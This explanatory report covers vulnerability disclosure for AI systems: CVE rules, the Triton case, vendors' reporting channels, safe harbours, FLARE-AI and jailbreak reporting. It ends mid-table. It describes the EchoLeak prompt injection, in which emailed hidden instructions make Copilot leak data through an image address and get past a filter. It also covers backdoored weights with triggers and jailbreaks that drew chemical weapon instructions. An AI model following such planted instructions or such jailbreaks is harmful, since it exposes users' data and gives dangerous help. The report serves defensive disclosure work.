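# Security advisories for AI systems, and what happens when nobody handles a known vulnerability

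## How security advisories work and what an AI deployment is made of

A security advisory is a published notice that describes a vulnerability in a product, the versions affected, and the available fix or mitigation. A vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows somebody to violate a security policy, for instance by reading files they are not allowed to access. Software companies and open-source projects have issued advisories for decades, and the organisations that run their products have a routine for responding. Someone reads the notice, checks whether the organisation has the product, and installs the corrected version.

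AI systems consist largely of ordinary software, so the usual advisory process applies to much of what they contain. They also include trained models, written instructions and connections to other companies' services. For these parts, it is less clear what counts as a version or who could fix a problem. People also report AI problems that may not breach any security policy, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The broader term "flaw" covers both these problems and vulnerabilities.

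### Who takes part

Much of the standard vocabulary comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports between the people who find problems and the people who can fix them. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling those who can fix a vulnerability before telling the public, under an agreed timetable. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

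CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* briefly defines the roles that follow from these phases. The finder identifies the vulnerability. The reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor, which is the company that supplies the product and could issue a fix. In an open-source project, the maintainer, the person or group that controls the code and its releases, fills the vendor's role. A coordinator such as CERT/CC is a third party that helps when the others cannot reach each other or many vendors share one problem. The deployer, here the deploying organisation, runs the product and has to install the fix. One party can hold several of these roles.

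Larger vendors usually have a product security team that receives vulnerability reports, gets engineers to confirm and fix the problem, and writes the advisory.

### From private report to published fix

Triton Inference Server, an open-source product of the chip company NVIDIA, is serving software, which loads trained models and answers requests to them. In 2025 researchers at the cloud security company Wiz audited the part of Triton that runs models written in Python. They found a chain of vulnerabilities that could let a remote attacker take complete control of the server without logging in. According to the timeline in Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, they reported the chain privately to NVIDIA on 15 May, and NVIDIA acknowledged the report the next day.

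Wiz was both finder and reporter. These roles were separate for another Triton vulnerability, an error message that leaked sensitive information. Two researchers from Sea Security found it, and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that takes outside researchers' discoveries to vendors, reported it to NVIDIA. The Zero Day Initiative (2025) published the advisory on 20 August, eleven weeks after NVIDIA received the report.

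Wiz's timeline has no entry between 16 May and 4 August. What a security team does in such an interval is better documented for curl, a widely used open-source tool and library for transferring data over networks. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, set out the steps in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), a post on daniel.haxx.se.

In September 2025 the curl security team had seven experienced maintainers. Three or four reports arrived each week through HackerOne, a website for private vulnerability reports, and on average someone answered within the hour. Validating a report then took hours to several days. Most reports did not identify a security problem, and the team closed them. Some described plain bugs, which the team moved to the public bug tracker. For the small fraction that did identify a security problem, the maintainers and the reporter worked out what triggers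 it and what harm it can do, agreed on a severity, and drafted a first patch.

How the team released a fix depended on that severity. curl's test system works on public source code, so the maintainers cannot finish a fix entirely in secret. They put fixes for low and medium problems into the public code early, without mentioning security, and held back fixes for high and critical ones until about 48 hours before a release. Releases normally came every eight weeks. The team seldom had to hold back a fix, because only two of about eighty vulnerabilities confirmed over roughly five years were rated above medium.

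The maintainers also wrote the advisory, which listed the affected versions and the exact code changes that introduced and fixed the problem. About a week before release, they alerted the people who package curl for open-source operating systems. On release day, they shipped the new version, published the vulnerability's details and made the original report public.

NVIDIA released the corrected version, 25.07, and a security bulletin on 4 August 2025, 81 days after Wiz's report. Wiz published its own account the same day.

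### CVE, CVSS and the National Vulnerability Database

NVIDIA gave the chain three identifiers: CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that the non-profit MITRE maintains with US government sponsorship. Each vulnerability in the catalogue has an identifier (the CVE ID) and an entry describing it (the CVE record), so that vendors, researchers and toolmakers can be sure they are referring to the same one.

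CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the IDs, each within a stated scope. NVIDIA is the CNA for its own products and curl for its own code, while MITRE takes requests for products whose suppliers are not CNAs. A CNA can reserve IDs in advance, so an ID doesn't show when somebody found the vulnerability. NVIDIA reserved CVE-2025-23319 on 14 January, four months before Wiz reported the vulnerability.

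A CVE record identifies a vulnerability but does not rank or repair it. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), a CNA should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists. The record must include a description, the type of vulnerability, a public reference and at least one product that is or might be affected. The rules only recommend listing a fixed version, and the required contents do not include a severity score. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* states that MITRE and the CNAs "do not assist in mitigating or patching vulnerabilities on the CVE list". People disagree about which AI weaknesses qualify for an ID.

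The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, with 9.0 and above counted as critical in current versions. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The base score, which databases usually show, reflects the vulnerability's innate characteristics, so it is the same for an isolated test machine as for a server full of customer records.

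The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which builds on the CVE list. The NVD typically takes in new CVE records within an hour, and its staff then add severity scores, weakness types and standard product names, a process called enrichment. Staff no longer enrich every record, a change that NIST (2026) announced in April.

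### From database entry to installed patch

NVIDIA published the CVE record for the first of its three identifiers on 6 August, two days after the bulletin. This met the requirement that a CNA publish within 72 hours of disclosure, but missed the recommended 24 hours. The record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), lists the affected product as Triton Inference Server on Windows and Linux, in "All versions prior to 25.07".

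Scanners are programs that compare the software installed on an organisation's machines with lists of known vulnerabilities. They need that phrase in a stricter form, as affected-product data, the machine-readable part of a record. OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, expresses the range as two events, with the problem entering at version 0 and ending at 25.07. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 8.1 and a standardised product name with the same upper limit. A scanner with this data will flag a server on version 25.06 but not one on 25.07, provided that it can find Triton on the machine.

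The last step is for the operator to install the fix. For Triton, that means upgrading both the server and its Python component to 25.07, which neither NVIDIA nor Wiz can do for them.

Open-source software often reaches its users through a distributor, which adds another wait for fixes. Debian's tracker page *CVE-2026-18924*, which covers a vulnerability in curl's library, lists corrected packages in the Linux distributor's two development branches. The packages in Debian 12 and Debian 13, the releases an organisation would more likely run on a server, are still listed as "vulnerable". The exposure window is the time between a vulnerability becoming public and a given deployment having protection from it. Its length can differ greatly between two organisations that run the same product.

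### The parts of an AI deployment

Triton is only one layer of a working AI system. Suppose an insurer builds an assistant to help its staff with claims. The insurer downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, and the assistant sends harder questions to a larger model that another company hosts.

The downloaded model is a file of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The insurer can replace the file or train the model further, but it cannot correct a faulty line as it could in source code. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* includes models among the "opaque objects" that developers build into their products and that source code reviews and most code analysis tools cannot examine.

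The insurer needs serving software, such as Triton, vLLM or SGLang, to run the model. This part of the deployment is the most like an ordinary product, with numbered releases and advisories. It depends on libraries, which are packages of shared code that other people maintain, and these are easy to overlook. Wiz pointed out that several other components of Triton depend on its vulnerable Python component, so a model may use that component even when the operator has configured the model to run without it. An operator who checked only that setting could have wrongly concluded that NVIDIA's bulletin did not apply.

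The assistant also needs tools, for example to search the claims database or send an email. Many tools now connect through MCP servers, which are programs that link an AI model to a tool or data source using a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The insurer may run an MCP server itself or connect to one run by someone else, who can change the program between requests.

The application surrounds these components and consists of the insurer's own code, the prompts (standing written instructions to the model) and the permissions that determine which data the model can reach and which actions it can take. The insurer can change any of it in an afternoon. But an outside advisory is unlikely to warn of a mistake there, since CNAs should not assign IDs to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available, so the insurer also has to do the vendor's work for the part it wrote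 itself.

A remotely hosted model is nearly the opposite case. CERT/CC notes that a cloud service provider may be both vendor and deployer, and this fits a company that hosts a model. The company can fix a problem for every customer without any of them installing anything. Customers see a model name and the model's answers, but have little means of checking what runs underneath. CVE records can cover such services, and the CVE Program has a tag for products that exist only in hosted form.

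| Part | Who can change it | Can the deploying organisation see its version? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights on its own machines | The publisher can release new weights; the deploying organisation can replace, retrain or withdraw its copy | Yes, if it recorded exactly which file it downloaded |
| Serving software | The vendor or maintainer writes the fix; the deploying organisation installs it | Yes |
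| Libraries | Each library's maintainer writes the fix; the deploying organisation installs it, or waits for the vendor that bundled the library | Usually, with a full package list; often not inside a bought product |
| Agent tools and MCP servers on its own machines | The maintainer writes the fix; the deploying organisation installs it or removes the tool | Yes |
| Agent tools and MCP servers run by others | The operator; the deploying organisation can only disconnect | Rarely |
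| Application, prompts and permissions | The deploying organisation, if it built them; for a bought application, mostly the vendor, though the customer often sets permissions | Yes for its own, if it keeps a history of changes; seldom for a vendor's prompts |
| Remotely hosted model | The provider; the customer can switch models or stop using the service | In part: a model name, sometimes with a date, but not the serving software |

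These parts also constrain one another. CERT/CC observes that an AI system can be hard to update when it depends on a specific version of a library or third-party model. The insurer might be unable to install a corrected library until the maintainers of its serving software support it.

### Where the sequence can break

More than one party can do some of the tasks between discovering a vulnerability and deploying a fix. In CERT/CC's table of roles and phases, a coordinator or a vendor can validate a report, devise a workaround and publish an advisory, and a finder or reporter can also publish. But only the vendor prepares the patch, and only the deployer installs the fix or mitigation.

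A known vulnerability can therefore go unhandled upstream, where a vendor or maintainer who supplies one of the parts may not receive the report or act on it. CERT/CC often finds new vendors unprepared for reports from outsiders, either because they are small and have no security team yet or because their engineers know their own field well but internet security poorly. A vulnerability can also go unhandled inside the deploying organisation, where the old version keeps running because nobody receives or acts on the vendor's public advisory.

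## Where a finder can report a flaw in an AI product

A person who finds a flaw in an AI product first has to work out whom to tell. This is simple for curl, because one small team reads every report. It is harder for the insurer's claims assistant. If an outside tester notices that the assistant sometimes reveals details from another customer's file, the cause could be the insurer's own permissions, an MCP server, or the larger model that another company hosts. The tester sees only the assistant's answers, so they can't easily tell which.

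### What a working channel contains

The finder needs an address to write to. Some companies publish one in security.txt, a standard website file for this purpose. Others have a security page or a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for valid reports. OpenAI has a public page that covers its bug bounty and a separate route for reporting security incidents.

The vendor should also state its scope, meaning which products people may test and which problems it will consider. It should list exclusions too, since a tester might otherwise spend weeks documenting something the vendor doesn't regard as a vulnerability. Testing can also break a computer misuse law or the product's terms of service, so the vendor needs to offer some legal protection. This is usually a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules.

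A stated response time helps the tester judge whether a lack of reply is a normal delay. If the vendor promises to acknowledge reports within three days and two weeks pass without a reply, the tester can reasonably try again or turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

The vendor also has to say what evidence it requires. For ordinary software, a version number and a list of steps often let an engineer reproduce the problem. But a model can give different answers to the same question, and a hosted model may change between tests. A useful report about a model therefore includes several inputs with their outputs, the exact model, how the tester accessed it, and when.

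Finally, whoever opens the report has to get it to a team that can change the affected part. The engineers who maintain an AI company's login system are probably not the people who train its model, and they probably can't change how the model answers questions.

### How many AI vendors have a channel

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting channels at 264 AI vendors. They drew the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories by the market research company Gartner, counting each company once. The sample includes model developers, makers of AI applications and suppliers of machine-learning platforms, but not firms that only put a chatbot on their website or sell AI consulting. For each vendor, they searched for a security.txt file, checked the main bug bounty platforms, ran web searches and read the company's site.

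Piao and colleagues found no channel for reporting security flaws, not even an email address, at 96 of the 264 vendors (36%). About a quarter of those 96 had some public statement about their security practices. Another 21 vendors offered only a contact address or similar channel. About 16% of the 264 accepted reports under a written policy without paying for them, and 40% ran a bug bounty. The researchers may have missed a few contacts, but a finder who searched less thoroughly would have missed them too.

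Only 8% of model providers had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, compared with 68% of vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than an application on the open internet. That might explain why their vendors feel less pressure to take reports.

Of the 264 vendors, 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. These policies also tended to be more complete in other respects. 67% included a safe harbour and 65% a commitment on response times, compared with 18% and 31% of the 120 policies that didn't mention AI. The response-time commitments ranged from a fixed 90 days to a promise to reply as soon as possible.

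### Which AI problems vendors accept

Piao and colleagues also recorded whether vendors accepted particular kinds of AI problem. The percentages here have a much smaller base than the ones above, because each is a share of the mentions of one problem in the 48 policies that mention AI. The 71% for prompt injection, for example, is 10 of 14 mentions.

| Problem | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope | Share in scope |
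|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction: copying a model's weights or behaviour by querying it | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection: input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking: getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination: false statements that a model presents as fact | 1 | 6 | 14% |

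Elsewhere, Piao and colleagues give 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, which don't match these counts. The difference hardly matters, since there are only seven mentions of hallucination.

Vendors were most willing to accept problems that they defined by the damage done, such as unauthorised access to data or tampering with a system. They put these problems in scope in 29 of 32 mentions (91%). This suggests that a report on the insurer's assistant is more likely to fall within scope if the tester writes "it reveals another customer's file" than "it is vulnerable to prompt injection", even if both are true.

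Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles. They called 46 vendors (17%) proactive. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29 added AI products or problems to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI, directed AI problems to an unpaid channel outside the main programme.

The largest group, 115 vendors (44%), said nothing about AI. Such vendors may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, didn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy but had fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. In this group, 49 vendors took reports through outside platforms, some of which had added AI categories to their submission forms. A finder could select the right category without knowing whether the vendor would accept the report.

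The remaining 103 vendors (39%) were labeled restrictive, but only seven of them explicitly refused AI reports. The other 96 had no reporting channel at all. These profiles don't quite match the earlier count of 48 vendors with policies that mention AI, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53. The difference is too small to change the broad picture.

These figures run to August 2025, and policies were changing quickly. At least twenty companies made AI-related updates in 2024, and more than fifteen did so in the first eight months of 2025, so some of the vendors whose policies had not addressed AI have probably updated them since.

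### Legal protection for people who test AI

A safe harbour written for security research may not cover everyone who tests an AI system. IBM's safe harbour (2025), for example, covers people who access a computer solely to test or investigate "a security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. Someone who checks whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice might meet the last two conditions without looking for a security flaw.

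US criminal enforcement policy has a similar gap. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug bounty company HackerOne, said that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

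A vendor can also stop a researcher by closing their account, without going to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed two voluntary commitments in response: a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue over good-faith research that follows established disclosure practices, and a technical safe harbour, under which it would not close the researcher's account.

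The most important condition in that proposal concerns who decides whether a finder acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic at the time reserved that decision for themselves. This weakens the protection considerably, because a company that dislikes a finding also gets to decide whether the finder is protected.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt. Those who do agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. HackerOne advises users of its older safe harbour for security research to look to common research practice when good faith is disputed, which gives them an external but loose standard.

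The AI safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the insurer adopted it, the tester would have the insurer's permission to probe the claims assistant. The tester would not have permission from the company that hosts the larger model behind it, even though a single question typed into the assistant could reach both systems.

### What reporting forms leave out

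Even when a finder has a channel and legal protection, the reporting form can fail to capture information that the recipient needs. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including forms from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, forms from security bodies such as CERT/CC and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and several databases of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Some of the security researchers among them tested an early version of a new form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

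Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form, CERT/CC's form, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. OpenAI's bug bounty form had four required fields, while CISA's form had between 18 and 20. MITRE's form for attacks on AI systems had 53 fields, 15 of them required.

The experts disagreed about how long a form should be. Finders wanted short forms and worried that a long list of compulsory questions would put people off. Recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce a problem and decide how urgent it was.

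Longer forms didn't reliably collect the right details. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the finder reached it, and where the finder was, since location affects which laws apply. Most reporting systems had a field only for the model's name, or left the rest to an open text box. Anthropic's Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it on a website, through a programming interface, or inside other companies' products such as Cursor. If the finder writes only "Claude", an engineer can't tell whether the fault is in the model or in the product around it.

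Recipients also wanted to know whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to. This affects how quickly they have to act, but only CERT/CC and Google had a field for it.

Eight of the 12 systems had some process for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Finders usually had to notify each company themselves, and many AI researchers didn't know about existing reporting channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

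### Sending one report to several recipients

To address this, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source website where a finder can write one report and send it to several organisations.

The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the ordinary submission and brings up guidance on contacting specialised authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. The finder must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30, including steps to reproduce the flaw and plans for publishing it.

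The website then turns the answers into a structured file that other programs can read. By default it doesn't store a copy, which reduces the risk of creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal. The finder can download the file or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies, incident databases and coordinators. The software suggests likely recipients based on the model and type of flaw, and delivers the report by email or directly into the recipient's system. Because recipients classify problems differently, it can also convert the report into other formats, including CERT/CC's.

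For the claims assistant, the tester could send one report to both the model's provider and CERT/CC. The insurer may well not be on the list, so the tester would still have to find its contact details. The tester may also not know which model the assistant uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies that build on other firms' models either pass relevant reports to the model provider or state which AI services they depend on and where to report flaws in them.

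FLARE-AI can deliver reports into VINCE, CERT/CC's online system for managing vulnerability cases. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team then review the report. If they think the case warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build the model into their products. They can also publish a vulnerability note and assign a CVE ID if the flaw qualifies.

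This review can show that other vendors share the same weakness. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the university who advised the project, pointed out that a person who reports a problem in one model isn't usually checking for that.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, favour a somewhat different arrangement, in which recipients subscribe to reports by subject. Meta could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to every report about cybersecurity. The finder would not need to know who was interested.

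It is too early to say how much either approach would help. Longpre and colleagues have feedback from people who tried prototypes, but they haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Recipients can also ignore a report, however well organised it is.

### Whether one process should take every flaw

FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of AI flaw, not only vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues chose this broad scope partly because finders struggle to categorize problems, and a narrow form excludes reports that somebody should read. The flaw is instead categorized after the finder has started the report.

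In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) also want a process that goes beyond security, but they think the ordinary vulnerability process needs substantial changes first. One difficulty is that people expect models to make mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, whereas a report of an easy way to get past the filter every time is valuable. Another is that someone who claims a model is biased may have chosen an unrepresentative set of examples.

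They propose judging each report against the model's own documentation. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. The vendor would have to publish that intent and scope in a model card, which describes the model's purpose and known limits. For a program that detects malicious software, the vendor might promise in the card a false alarm rate of 0.001 and a miss rate of 0.1 for customers with more than 100 machines. One missed file would then be an expected error, but a customer with that many machines and a miss rate of 0.3 would have a flaw to report.

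The finder submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the model card. The vendor first checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the stated intent. It can also reject the report on statistical grounds. If the finder disagrees, an independent panel hears the appeal and can examine confidential data that the vendor doesn't want to show the finder. Once the vendor accepts a flaw, it keeps the samples and tests later versions of the model against them, since a problem can return after an update.

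The vendor writes the card and could leave out anything embarrassing. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which makes flaws in a particular use reportable if enough people use the model that way, even if the vendor never intended it. The proposal still depends on vendors writing precise cards and accepting the panel's decisions. Organisers tried out the process, including the panel, at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference, and Longpre and colleagues consider this evidence that it is feasible. But the participants there were willing, and a vendor might be less cooperative when a ruling affects a product it is selling.

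Many vendors prefer to keep content problems out of their vulnerability programmes. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They typically affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm to other users hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google's bounty rewards only the first person to report a problem.

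Piao and colleagues found similar reasoning elsewhere. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said they couldn't reliably reproduce such problems. OpenAI wrote that model safety problems are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". A bounty team that accepted reports of every false or offensive chatbot answer might also have little time left for reports of stolen data.

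The separation also creates confusion. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that Google's new programme excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, although Google encouraged people to report them by other means. Longpre and colleagues looked at Google's form in January 2026 and found that three of its four categories of prompt attack were in scope. Google may have changed its rules, or it may accept a prompt injection when the result is a security breach. A finder would have to read the policy closely to know.

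Separate channels also leave much of the publicly reported harm outside formal disclosure. Piao and colleagues matched about 320 publicly reported incidents to vendors in their sample, and 41% involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Only 5% of vendors put such problems in scope. The incident data come largely from news coverage, which probably includes offensive chatbots more often than quietly fixed security bugs. Piao and colleagues recommend a dedicated safety channel and monitoring of trends, but do not argue that vulnerability programmes should accept these problems. Their approach would be reasonable if the separate channels worked.

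### The criticism of jailbreak reporting

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that reporting channels mostly don't work for jailbreaks. Both are researchers who report such problems, so their account gives the finder's side. They are mainly concerned with jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, which would be dangerous to publish before they are fixed.

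By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for jailbreak reports. Both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The developer then grades the report against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's bounty terms forbid participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Under its general vulnerability policy, however, Anthropic supports publication and asks only to coordinate the timing, as CyberScoop reported.

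Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that there is a good reason for some secrecy. They object to agreements that have no end date and leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. They also think developers have an incentive to rate jailbreaks as less serious than they are, since a severe finding is bad publicity.

Outside the bounties, the reporting channels can be very limited. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product reporting, which let them flag a bad response but not describe the method that produced it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a report to the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI), with evidence that a jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

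They suggest that developers may leave reports unanswered partly for fear of liability, because a written record of a known risk could later help someone sue them. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular case. They also dispute Google's position that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and say that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. If they are right, that weakens the argument that these problems don't suit a disclosure process because nobody can fix them.

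One existing channel comes close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks that make its Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks, and anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected vendors. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Within days of Fable 5's launch, the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel's openness to this outside pressure.

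Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask other developers to keep similar channels open all year, publish their grading criteria and limit their non-disclosure agreements. Eventually, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreak reports, grade them consistently and notify every affected developer at once. Developers would jointly fund the rewards and have a limited time to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. They regard FLARE-AI's connection to CERT/CC as a first step towards such a body, though it still depends on developers choosing to engage.

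## Which AI weaknesses get a public identifier, and who assigns it

A vendor can receive a report, fix the problem and tell its customers without the problem ever entering the CVE catalogue. This matters to organisations that run the product, because scanners and many advisories refer to vulnerabilities by CVE ID. Bug bounty rules don't determine which problems get an ID, since a vendor may pay for a jailbreak that doesn't qualify or exclude a vulnerability that does.

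### The tests for a CVE ID

The CVE Program introduced a new version of its rules for CNAs on 25 August 2026. In these rules, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" an option.

The CNA first decides whether a vulnerability exists. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means reading, changing or blocking something without permission. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Behaviour with no security impact should not count.

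A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should assign an ID when it has reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, the vulnerability is public or likely to become so, and the case falls within its scope. It can't base the decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules list AI and cloud services as examples. A CNA therefore can't reject a report just because the weakness is in a model. If it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign the ID.

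Other rules set how many IDs to assign. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one ID. A product that is vulnerable because of how it uses another product's functions gets its own ID, unless there is no secure way to use those functions. In that case, a single ID covers all the products that use them. This could matter a great deal for models, since thousands of applications can use the same one.

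### Five AI cases under the rules

**Code that runs when a program loads a model.** Many models come as pickle files, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data. The instructions run when a program opens the file. If serving software opens a pickle file from an untrusted source without restrictions, whoever made the file can take over the server. This is an ordinary vulnerability in the serving software and easily qualifies for an identifier, though the maintainer may object that the software was meant to open only trusted files. The malicious file is different, because a CNA must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability.

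In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security described EchoLeak, a vulnerability in which hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The attacker emails an employee instructions for the assistant, worded as if they were meant for the employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, it may retrieve this email along with confidential material. The model then follows the instructions and puts confidential data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser requests the image automatically, which sends the data out without the employee clicking on anything.

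Microsoft assigned EchoLeak the ID CVE-2025-32711 and fixed it on its own servers. EchoLeak fits the definition of a vulnerability well because it let an outsider read data they had no permission to see. The attack also got past a Microsoft filter for prompt injections, but that alone might not have qualified it for an ID.

A jailbreak might get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. The answer may be dangerous, but the user hasn't gained access to anyone's data or system, so it is doubtful that the jailbreak has a security impact in the CVE sense. Even if the CNA regards the model's safeguards as a security mechanism, the jailbreak may still not qualify, because the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation techniques should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.

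This wording is new. In the 2024 version of the CVE Program's rules, the example of an exception was a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern but fails to. A vendor that advertised a filter against a named jailbreak might have fallen under that exception. Now the finder would do better to show a defect in the filter, such as that it stops reading after a certain number of characters. A jailbreak could also qualify because of the access gained, if it let the user reach another customer's records through the chatbot's tools.

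**Deliberately backdoored weights.** An attacker can train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. CNAs may, but don't have to, treat a product that someone has modified to be malicious as a vulnerability. The clearest case is an attacker who breaks into a publisher's account and replaces its model with a backdoored copy. The case is less clear if someone trains a backdoored model and publishes it under their own name. Nobody has modified a legitimate product, and a CNA might see the file as malicious code, which can't get an ID, though it is debatable whether weights are "code". An organisation that downloads the file faces much the same danger in both cases.

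A flaw in a hosted service can get an ID, with the tag for hosted services, even though customers have nothing to install. For example, the company that hosts the insurer's larger model might mix up two sessions and return one customer's text to another. EchoLeak is a real example of a vulnerability that only the provider could repair.

But the provider has a lot of control over whether a record appears. The rules recommend, but don't require, that a CNA disclose a vulnerability and assign an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if others need to act or assess their risk. They also forbid a CNA to assign an ID to a vulnerability it doesn't intend to disclose, unless the information is public or will become so anyway. A provider that discovers the mixed-up sessions itself can therefore fix them quietly and leave no record. The insurer would then have no reason to check whether its policyholders'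 details had leaked.

### NVIDIA's case against IDs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that nearly all proposed model CVEs describe something other than a vulnerability in the model. Some concern the software around the model, such as a loader that runs code from a pickle file, and should be assigned to that software. Others concern tampering with weights or training data, which NVIDIA would mostly handle by checking where files come from and whether they are authentic. The rest describe statistical properties of models, such as memorising training data, that applications have to guard against.

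NVIDIA bases this argument on a comparison with SQL injection, in which an application passes an attacker's text to a database, which runs it as a command. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application for not checking the text. NVIDIA sees attacks on models the same way. If someone copies a model by sending it huge numbers of queries, for example, the service should have limited access or returned less detailed output.

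NVIDIA proposes deciding whether a model should have an ID by asking whether it has failed its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. It almost always answers no to both, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the same kinds of attack. It makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned training data that plants a reproducible backdoor in particular weights.

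NVIDIA publishes both models and serving software, so it has some stake in the answer. But its position would place more of the responsibility on products like its own Triton.

The five cases support some parts of the argument better than others:

| Case | Is the weakness outside the weights? | Is it common to most models? | Who could act on an ID? |
|---|---|---|---|
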